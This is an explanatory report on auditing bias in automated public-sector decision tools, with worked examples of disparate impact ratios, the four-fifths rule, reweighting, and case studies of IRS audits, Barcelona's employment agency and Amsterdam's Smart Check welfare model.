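The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) checked progress in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 of them that year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. A new scoring model had largely replaced the old one. In August 2024 the IRS began a pilot that looks for wrongly claimed business expenses, partly to test the researchers' finding about more complex returns. The IRS had also worked with the Social Security Administration to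 fill in missing data on parents, but data on many fathers was still missing, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers.

Halving the number of audits means fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but if the selection method stayed the same, a Black claimant would still be about three or four times as likely to be audited as another claimant. TIGTA found that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and no results yet from its new methods. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

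That work may have stalled since then. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had closed the Treasury's equity team and had probably held up efforts to correct the bias. The Washington Times (2026) reported a GAO finding that staff cuts had disrupted the IRS's AI projects and that fewer audits meant less data for training its models. Federal rules on improper payments still effectively require the IRS to audit some credit claims at random. These random audits give future auditors a benchmark, as long as the sample is large enough to compare groups.

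## Following a bias from the data to the decisions

A wrong label or a group missing from the data harms people only if it changes what an organisation decides about them. Several steps usually lie between the data and the decision, and each can widen a gap between groups, narrow it or add a new one.

### Measuring the gap at every stage

The auditor starts by drawing the whole process, from first contact to final decision, including stages that use no software, such as a clerk returning an incomplete form. For each stage she notes who decides, what record the decision leaves and what happens to the people who drop out. She then calculates the stage's disparate impact ratio by comparing the share of each group that gets through, counting only people who reached that stage.

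Suppose the benefits office promises payment within a week to anyone who gets through three stages.

| Stage | Group A getting through | Group B getting through | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk accepts the form as complete | 6,400 of 8,000 (80%) | 1,440 of 2,000 (72%) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The tool does not flag the application | 5,120 of 6,400 (80%) | 1,037 of 1,440 (72%) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
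| A caseworker approves it without questions | 4,096 of 5,120 (80%) | 746 of 1,037 (72%) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The ratios multiply, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73, so group B's chance of fast payment is about 27% lower than group A's. Auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The combined ratio falls below that threshold, but three teams that each checked only their own stage would all report a pass.

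Ratios can also cancel out. A ratio of 0.75 at one stage and 1.33 at the next gives 1.0 overall, but favoring others at the second stage does not help the people who lost out at the first.

The result depends on which outcome the auditor counts. At each of the office's stages, 20% of group A and 28% of group B fail, so B fails at 1.4 times A's rate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that switching between the good and the bad outcome generally changes the ratio. When most people pass, the disparity looks mild as a ratio of pass rates and severe as a ratio of failure rates, so it is best to report both.

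An audit should also report the group sizes and a margin of error or significance test with each ratio. The first stage's 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. With groups of 80 and 20 applicants, the margin would be about 21 points, but the ratio would still be 0.9.

### Where the 0.8 benchmark comes from

According to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009), a Californian panel of 32 professionals drew up the 80% rule for judging employment tests in 1971, and the state published it in October 1972. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The codified text (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC, 2024) compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of "adverse impact".

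The agencies call the four-fifths threshold a "rule of thumb" in the questions and answers published as the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, and never meant it to decide a case by itself. They give examples where it fails in each direction. In one, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic White applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact. In the other, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a White one would give Black applicants the higher rate. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule can often raise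 false alarms and also miss real differences.

A ratio below 0.8 also does not establish discrimination in court. Watkins and colleagues describe a longer procedure, in which the parties first argue about whom to compare. For firefighters serving Brooklyn, the comparison group could be the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts then give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and an employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity.

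A ratio of 1 is equally inconclusive. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand fairness*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders ask whether an auditor should approve an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates. The selection rates are equal, but something has kept women from applying. They also imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If the company accepts men and women at equal rates, a model trained on its decisions will learn to apply a higher standard to women, and its selection rates will show no gap.

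The Guidelines call for testing the whole process first, and agencies usually look at single stages only if the whole process fails. That order would catch the benefits office's three ratios of 0.9, but it would miss an unfair stage whose effect doesn't show in the overall result.

Developers also use the benchmark as a target when building models. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, contrast this with its legal use, which is to check whether a practice has already caused disproportionate harm. They warn that making it a target changes incentives and invites gaming. For instance, a supplier could raise its ratio by passing more women through an early screen, knowing that interviewers would reject them.

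The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to them from its federal hiring rules. The EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive guidelines from January 2027. However, National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statute behind disparate impact claims stays in force. Employees and state agencies can still bring such claims. Auditors will probably keep using the 0.8 threshold out of habit, with less official backing.

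### Splitting the results

An overall ratio mixes people in different situations. If one group has lower incomes, a gap in loan approvals may partly reflect income. To account for this, Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe conditional measures, which compare people with similar finances and average the differences.

The choice of condition can also hide a bias. Suppose the benefits office's tool flags half of the applicants whom caseworkers have investigated before and 5% of everyone else. It then flags 9.5% of group A and 14% of group B, a ratio of 1.47. Splitting the results by past investigation gives a ratio of exactly 1 in both parts. But this split hides a bias in the investigations themselves, because caseworkers had investigated B at twice the rate of A although both groups made errors equally often. Before splitting the results by any factor, the auditor should ask whether the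 organisation's earlier decisions shaped it, and should report the results with and without the split.

Comparing groups by a combination of protected attributes can reveal gaps that comparing them by one attribute misses. If an employer shortlists 30 younger women, 10 older women, 10 younger men and 30 older men from 100 people in each subgroup, women and men have the same selection rate, and so do the two age groups, but older women are a third as likely to be shortlisted as older men. The agencies, however, saw no obligation to compare subgroups such as Black women and White men, reasoning that a neutral procedure with no impact on whole groups is unlikely to have one on a subgroup.

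### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) used these steps to audit Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers by searching a commercial platform called TalentClue. The data contained about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

| Stage | Who decides | What the agency lacks |
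|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | A procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Analyst takes the vacancy | Agency | A way to compare one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3. Choice of search terms | Analyst | Any record of the terms |
| 4. Search | Analyst and TalentClue | The platform's matching logic, and records of which filters analysts used |
| 5. Profiles come back | TalentClue | Information on who was left out |
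| 6. Shortlisting | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. Interviews and hiring | Employer | Systematic data on outcomes |

The filters in the fourth stage include sex and age, so an analyst could exclude people directly and leave no trace.

The final hiring figures showed no statistically significant difference between women and men. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times that of men. This is limited evidence of fairness, because a gap of this size becomes significant only with about 3,300 hires or more, and the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

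The shortlists showed larger gaps.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for other jobs. Analysts also shortlisted a smaller share of women than men aged 46 to 55 (10.4% compared with 13.3%).

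The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is not clearly below 0.8. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times, but that calculation only tests whether men's and women's shortlisting rates differ. Even with 50,000 men and 50,000 women in this salary band, the ratio's margin of error would run from about 0.75 to 0.82. The true margin is probably wider, because the standard test treats every entry as independent and one candidate can appear in many entries. The three salary bands must also omit some entries, perhaps vacancies with no recorded salary, because men's shortlisting rate across all vacancies was 11.89%, higher than in any band.

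Vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men. A gap against women remained within 15 of 20 sectors, which helped to rule out the explanation that women simply work in worse-paid fields. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates and 14.6% of the shortlist. An auditor can compare the two groups by dividing each group's share of the shortlist by its share of matched candidates, then dividing the women's result by the men's: (14.6 / 27.0) / (85.4 / 73.0), or about 0.46.

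People aged 55 and over were missing altogether, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their absence showed up only in the comparison with official labour statistics, because a group with no entries has no selection rate from which to calculate a ratio. Galdón-Clavell offers three possible reasons: older people never reached the platform, searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or someone had cut them from the dataset. A count of effectively zero over five years looks more like the result of a cut-off in the data or the registration system than of prejudice by many separate analysts, who would probably have let a few people through.

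Results for small groups are less reliable. The agency shortlisted 3.51% of the entries for non-binary people, less than a third of the rate for men, but there were only 285 such entries and about 10 shortlistings. Galdón-Clavell calls this result indicative. The figures for people from outside the EU are worse because they are inconsistent. The audit gives the size of this group as 242 and the share forwarded to employers as 0.077%, but even one person out of 242 would be 0.41%. At least one of those numbers must be wrong or describe something else.

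Missing data also affect the main comparison. Gender was absent from 24.0% of records and country of origin from 14.5%. But the audit counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave very few of the 497,000 entries without a gender. The 24.0% may refer to candidates rather than entries. Without clarification, a reader cannot tell how many people the gender comparison leaves out.

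The shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to about 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, which would shrink any gap measured in points. But if the groups were about equal in size, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one would still have risen from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so the overall fall can't explain all of the improvement. The 2017 figures are shaky, however, because they cover only the last four months of that year. Galdón-Clavell argues that one-off audits in 2017 and 2022 would have reached quite different conclusions.

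The audit could not establish why women did worse. The mix of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' choices could each have contributed, and the data lacked the qualifications, skills and work experience needed to separate their effects. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts matched people to vacancies. But the chart of salary bands refers to the role "applied to", and if candidates applied for particular jobs, their preferences could matter.

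Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which develops auditing software and whose method the audit used. The audit's main recommendation, continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, would create business for such firms. The European Union funded the work, and the funding limited it to bias and fairness. None of this undermines the ratios, since anyone with the data could recalculate them. Another team should still check them, along with the conclusion that regular audits are not enough.

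### Testing whether a data fault causes the gap

Tracing shows where a gap appears. To find out whether a fault in the data causes it, the auditor has to change only the fault. The most direct way is to train the model twice, with and without the fault, and apply the same threshold to both sets of scores.

Suppose the benefits office's tool has one useful input, the applicant's district, and that 80% of group B but 20% of group A live in the north. Within each group, errors are equally common in the north and south. The developers count the 8,800 unexamined applications as correct, which makes the recorded error rate 1% for A and 2% for B. The recorded rate is 1.5% in the north, where 1,600 people from each group live, and about 1.06% in the south. The office can carry out 1,000 investigations and starts with the highest scores, picking at random among ties.

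| How the developers train the tool | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unexamined applications count as correct, group included | 0 (0%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Unexamined applications count as correct, group deleted | 500 (6.25%) | 500 (25%) |
| Investigated applications only, group deleted | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) |

The last two versions differ only in how they treat unexamined applications. Changing that treatment removes the whole gap, so this labelling fault caused it. The hospital study described earlier used the same logic when its researchers trained models that differed only in their label.

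In practice, the 1,200 investigated cases might by chance show slightly more errors in one district, and a tool that ranks people would then send every investigation there. The auditor should therefore retrain the tool many times on random resamples of the data and check that the fault changes the results more than resampling does. She needs the training data and code to do this. In Barcelona she would have had neither, but she could still have asked analysts to repeat searches with the sex and age filters switched off.

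If the real data are too messy to repair, she can work in the other direction and plant a known bias in clean data:

1. Start with data whose correct labels she knows, either artificial records or a random review sample.
2. Train the model and record the gap in its decisions.
3. Add one fault to one group, such as marking 5% of its sound applications as errors.
4. Retrain with the same settings, apply the same threshold and compare the decisions with the correct labels.
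5. Repeat with weaker and stronger versions of the fault.

Several teams have built data for such tests. *FairSelect* (2026) starts with artificial clinical records that have no dominant bias, then creates versions that each isolate one problem, such as measurements that are shifted for a single group. A framework reprinted in Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) generates artificial data with biases that the user chooses. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulate a whole loan process with two groups of applicants, so they can add a bias to the process that produces the data as well as to the finished records.

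The size of a planted fault can be a poor predictor of the size of its effect. In the previous section's experiment on pictures of celebrities, increasing the damage to the labels by half roughly tripled the true accuracy gap, from 5.5 to 17.0 points, so a test at one level of damage would have poorly predicted the gap at the other.

The benefits office's simple tool responds even more abruptly. Suppose the auditor starts from the true records and marks 5% of group B's sound applications as errors. B's recorded error rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the north's becomes 12.25%, compared with 10.3% in the south. All 1,000 investigations go to the north, so the tool flags 25% of B and 6.25% of A. A 4.5-point gap in the labels becomes a gap of almost 19 points in the flags. Marking only 1% of the sound applications would have had the same effect, because any difference between the districts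 determines their ranking. A tool with many inputs would usually respond more gradually.

Planting a bias in the data shows that a fault can produce a gap, but not that it did so in the tool under audit. The argument is stronger if the auditor first estimates the size of the real fault, for example by having reviewers reread old files, and then plants a bias of that size. If the resulting gap is much smaller than the real one, something else must also be contributing to it. The test shows how the bias changes which cases the tool flags, but the auditor can't trace its effect on decisions without knowing how staff respond to scores.

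### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the group column from the benefits office's tool reduced the gap, but group B was still four times as likely as group A to be investigated. The faulty labels still made B look riskier, and the district acted as a proxy for the deleted column. If the developers deleted the district too, another proxy could take its place.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues give an example in which the missing information was never recorded. A recruiter is influenced by candidates' clothes, more often in women's favour, but makes no note of what they wore. A model trained on the recruiter's decisions has no data on the clothes, but if other inputs reveal sex, it can learn to favour women. Models that process text or images may pick up such attributes without an obvious proxy. *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic data* (2021) notes that earlier research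 found traces of race, gender and age in models' internal representations even when developers had not used those attributes in training.

Deleting an attribute works when a model responds to the attribute itself, as one language model did in the emergency-care tests described earlier. But those tests used pairs of cases identical apart from the patient's sex. Real male and female patients differ in many recorded ways, so a model could still treat them unequally after their sex is deleted.

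Deleting the attribute can also make the problem harder to find. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) warns that the effect can persist through proxies while becoming less apparent, and that controlling for proxies requires the full data. An organisation that removes the attribute from the model's inputs should therefore keep it in a separate, protected file for testing, where the law permits, and recalculate the ratios each time the developers remove an input.

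## Correcting the data and checking that the correction holds

Retraining the benefits office's tool without its faulty labels removed the whole gap between the groups, so the office knows what to repair. Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of methods that instead adjust a model until a chosen fairness measure is equal across groups. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that such methods can be ineffective or even harmful because they ignore the cause of the gap. Groups may have different false positive rates because the model predicts poorly for one group or because the outcome is more common in one group. A higher rate of the outcome may come from bad labels or from real inequality, which call for different responses.

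### Matching the correction to the fault

| Fault | Correction that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from one group | Collect more cases, or inputs that predict well for that group | New cases repeat any prejudice in the labels |
| Careless or prejudiced labels | Have trained staff examine cases under clearer instructions | It is slow, and some outcomes are lost for good |
| A target that measures the wrong thing | Change the target | The records may not contain a better one |
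| Earlier decisions that examined one group more | Draw a random review sample, or reweight the old cases | Weights cannot stand in for types of case nobody examined |
| Sound scores but too many or too few flags | Move the threshold | Fewer wrong flags usually means more missed cases |
| No advantage over a simpler method, or data nobody can repair | Abandon the tool | The old process may be biased too |

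Collecting more cases helps when a model was trained on too few people from a group. Otherwise, the problem may be the inputs. For instance, diabetes during pregnancy helps to predict heart disease in women, so a model without that input may do worse for them. Weerts interviewed 14 people who work with data in or for the Dutch public sector and similar organisations. They sometimes collected more cases but seldom added new inputs, which are often very expensive to collect.

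Labels that reflect prejudice are harder to work around. If a recruiter rejected good candidates out of prejudice against a group, nobody knows which of the rejected candidates were good. A model adjusted to accept more people from that group may therefore accept the wrong ones.

Some developers set a separate threshold for each group. This can equalise almost any single measure, but the organisation then bases decisions partly on a protected attribute. Dutch law forbids this with few exceptions, such as measures that help women or ethnic minorities overcome a disadvantage. Separate thresholds can also close a gap without helping anyone. Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants. The city could have met its own fairness standard by lowering the threshold for Dutch applicants until the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of them too, but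 it would then have investigated more innocent people.

An organisation may also have to abandon a tool for legal reasons. Weerts explains that in the Netherlands, a tool that disadvantages a protected group without achieving its purpose is unlawful discrimination. Even an effective tool can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative costs only slightly more or works almost as well. That alternative could be better information instead of software. One interviewee pointed out that some groups face more checks because they more often send in the wrong details or don't know about a payment they owe, which clearer information could prevent.

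None of the 14 used the standard technical corrections, and several were reluctant to use them or opposed them. They preferred to find the cause of a gap and deal with it directly.

### Reweighting the benefits office's records

Reweighting gives some training cases more influence than others and leaves every label as it is. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examine the most common version, in which each case gets this weight:

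weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of cases that would have that combination if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1, and one that is more common gets a weight below 1.

Suppose the benefits office stores its 8,800 uninvestigated applications as correct. Its records then show errors in 1% of group A and 2% of group B, or 1.2% overall.

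| Group and label | Cases | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, error recorded | 80 | 0.96% | 0.80% | 1.2 |
| A, no error recorded | 7,920 | 79.04% | 79.20% | 0.998 |
| B, error recorded | 40 | 0.24% | 0.40% | 0.6 |
| B, no error recorded | 1,960 | 19.76% | 19.60% | 1.008 |

The 80 recorded errors in group A now count as 96, and the 40 in group B count as 24. Both groups have a weighted error rate of 1.2% (96 / 8,000 and 24 / 2,000). The north and south of the city also have equal rates, so the tool that used an applicant's district would no longer select applicants from the north at a higher rate. It would send 10% of each group to an investigator.

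The correction works because the true error rates are equal. It does not find the 880 errors that nobody recorded, so the model would still estimate each applicant's chance of an error at 1.2% when it is really 10%. Training only on the investigated applications would give the right rate without any weights. The correction also requires a learning method that can use weights, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias corrections, notes.

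Now suppose the office had investigated everyone thoroughly and found errors in 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The overall rate would be 12%, and the formula would again give recorded errors a weight of 1.2 in A and 0.6 in B. This time the weights would erase a real difference. The model would learn a rate of 12% for both groups, which is too high for A and much too low for B. Because the weights are the same in both situations, the office needs evidence about the true rates, such as a random review sample, before it reweights.

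Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm from reweighting in simulations where every label was correct. They created 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and risk, then trained models with and without weights. The harm was greatest when a group made up 20% of the population and had the higher rate of the outcome, 13.5% compared with 10%. Reweighting raised the share of that group's cases that the model missed by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank, but about three-quarters of this narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

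Postpartum depression shows why it matters what causes recorded rates to differ between groups. If a minority group really has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighting makes the model miss more of them. If doctors screen that group less and so record too few cases, the group looks healthier than it is, and reweighting can partly correct the error. Weerts would allow reweighting of data skewed by earlier decisions if the data still cover the population well enough, but thinks most organisations will need a new random sample.

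### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, the welfare model described in the first section. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began the design in 2019 and hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, number of registered addresses and earlier benefits. They tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

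In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives. The city dropped some inputs, including age, because the council objected. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, calling the tool disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city had chosen to equalise the false positive share. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to its effect on vulnerable groups. To test the model, the city scored applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a tool, and found that the caseworkers erred in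 the opposite direction from the model.

| Process | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30%; non-Western, by almost 100% |
| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | Men, about as much as before | Almost no difference |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

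After the first test, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases labelled "investigation worthy", it gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city did not try to correct any other bias.

Reweighting almost closed the gap the city had targeted. But full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and it widened that difference. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned of a similar problem with combinations of characteristics. He argued that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

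In the live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register gives April to July. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked it further, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The model's bias had reversed and was now against women and Dutch applicants. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them and was barely better than caseworkers at picking applications worth investigating.

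According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This contradicts Lighthouse Reports' less favorable account of performance, which is the stronger of the two because it was based on counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city supplied. But neither account had a comparison group, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

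In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted to keep testing for about another year. The city council agreed to the closure the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

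Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested using such a model instead to look for people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

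### Why the bias may have reversed

Cases labelled "investigation worthy" were far more common in the training data than in ordinary casework. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was therefore too low for real applicants, which would explain why the model flagged so many of them. A higher threshold would have reduced the flags but might not have corrected the new bias.

The mismatch could have caused the reversal if the weights offset a gap that existed among past investigations but not among new applicants. For example, suppose the benefits office starts to investigate both groups equally, and its next records show errors in 1.2% of each. If the developers keep last year's corrective weights of 1.2 for group A and 0.6 for group B, the model will learn rates of about 1.4% for A and 0.7% for B, which biases it against A.

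The applicants may also have changed between 2022 and the summer of 2023, or the staff may have judged flags differently. Their judgements had no consequences in the first test but led to real investigations in the pilot, and deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective. If staff became stricter with one group's files, they would have confirmed more of that group's flags, and its count of wrong flags would have fallen even if the model treated everyone as before.

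Chance could also explain some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, making women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap is 3.3 points, but chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.7 points in either direction. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, the gap of 4.4 points would be just outside the range expected from chance. The finding about women is therefore weaker than "22% more likely" suggests.

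The earlier success is also uncertain. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they led to similar conclusions. The city had also decided to reweight because of what it saw in the 2021–22 applications, so those applications were no longer an independent test of the result.

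An auditor with the individual records could narrow down the cause by scoring the pilot applications with the original model. If that model also flagged Dutch applicants too often, the applicants or the judgements had probably changed. If it still flagged non-Dutch applicants too often, the weights would be the more likely cause. But the original model would flag some people whom the reweighted model had passed, and it may be that nobody examined those applications thoroughly.

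It is also unclear whether reweighting suited the fault. Weights could partly correct the higher rate of "worth investigating" labels among non-Dutch applications if caseworkers' prejudice produced it, but if the difference was real, the city was in the situation that Ionescu and colleagues simulated. A blind rereading of old files might have given the city some idea of which explanation was true before it chose a correction.

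### Why the error measures conflict

Equalising the false positive share could not make Smart Check fair by every measure. The original model's false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants (39.6% compared with 33.3%), but its false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants (43.9% compared with 25.9%).

An identity connects these figures. The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group that should be flagged. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, which equals 1 minus the false discovery rate. The *detection rate* is the share the tool flags among those who should be flagged.

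false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

The formula comes from writing the ratio of wrong flags to right flags in two ways and solving for the false positive rate. Wrong flags make up a share of the group equal to the false positive rate × (1 − p), and right flags make up a share equal to the detection rate × p. The first share divided by the second equals (1 − precision) / precision.

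For Dutch applicants, whose base rate was 47%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.47 / 0.53 × 0.396 / 0.604 × 0.445, or about 25.9%. For non-Dutch applicants, whose base rate was 59.7%, it gives 0.597 / 0.403 × 0.333 / 0.667 × 0.593, or about 43.9%. Non-Dutch applicants had a higher false positive rate despite better precision because their base rate and detection rate were also higher. Better precision alone would have made their false positive rate 0.76 times the Dutch rate, but the higher base rate multiplied it by 1.67 and the higher detection rate by 1.33. Together, the three factors make it about 1.7 times the Dutch rate.

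The identity leads to an impossibility theorem. If two groups have different base rates, a tool cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Within limits, a tool can equalise any two of the three.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The theorem only rules out closing all the gaps completely. Reweighting in Amsterdam did narrow the gap in false positive rates and considerably widen the gap in false discovery rates, but all the gaps can shrink together if the tool becomes more accurate. Suppose a better model detected 90% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, in both groups, with the same base rates as before.

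| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | Original model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 | 11 |
| False positive rate | 18 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | 2 |
| False positive share | 4 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 15 | 0 |

It is unclear whether anyone could build such a model from Amsterdam's data, but a supplier who blames a gap on the theorem should still have to show that better data or inputs would not reduce the gap.

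Bad labels can also make fairness measures appear to conflict when they do not. At the benefits office, both groups have a true error rate of 10%, so the theorem does not prevent a tool from treating them equally on all three measures. But the office's records show error rates of 1% and 2%, so anyone relying on them would conclude that some unfairness was unavoidable.

### Testing a correction before relying on it

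Before anyone changes the data, the auditor should write down which gap the correction is meant to narrow, how small that gap has to become, and which other results must not get worse. Otherwise a developer can try several corrections and report whichever measure happens to improve.

The test must use cases that played no part in training the model or choosing the correction, and they should resemble the people the tool will score. A random review sample of recent applications meets both conditions. The sample must also be large enough to measure the difference in error rates between groups. If a tool wrongly flags about 15% of each group, the auditor needs about 1,130 people from each to measure that difference with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A pilot of 1,600 people would be too small even if half came from each group.

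The auditor should then report each group's wrong flags and missed cases before and after the correction. A single figure for the gap between groups would not show whether one group's treatment had improved or the other's had worsened. She should also include groups the correction did not target, such as the parents in Amsterdam, and a few combinations of groups chosen in advance.

Retraining with weaker and stronger weights shows how much the result depends on their exact size. At the benefits office, weights halfway between 1 and the full correction would be 1.1 for recorded errors in group A and 0.8 for those in group B. The recorded rates would then be about 1.1% and 1.6%. The north would still look slightly riskier, so the district tool would send every investigation there, and the gap in its decisions would not shrink.

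Finally, the organisation can score new applications for a few months without acting on the scores, while staff who cannot see the scores fully examine a random sample of the applications. In its first test, Amsterdam re-examined applications that the model had flagged, which works well for counting wrong flags but poorly for finding the people the model missed.

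## How a tool's decisions shape its future data

A correction that works at release can fail later because the tool's decisions start to change the data it receives. Researchers rarely test corrections for this. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a bias correction over repeated rounds of retraining, in simulations or on live users. Of these, 22 concerned recommender systems, which choose what to show people on video, music and shopping platforms. Only about a quarter of the 24 measured both fairness and performance. An auditor in a social service therefore has to work out largely for herself where the tool's decisions could affect its future data.

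### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what the decision changes. Its examples mostly concern loans, college admissions and online platforms, but each loop has a counterpart in social services.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People investigated without cause stop applying for benefits, so later data contain fewer people like them | Representation |
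| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A low score keeps a jobseeker off a training course, and she becomes harder to employ | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | A child protection visit finds nothing but adds an entry to the family's file, and the tool counts entries | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result that later becomes a label | A dropout warning brings a pupil extra teaching, and the pupil graduates | Measurement |
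| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A benefits office learns the truth only about applications it investigates | Representation |

A remedy for one type of loop may do nothing for another. A random review sample can repair a model loop by adding cases the tool would have ignored, but it cannot repair an individual loop, because it would accurately record that the jobseeker has become harder to employ.

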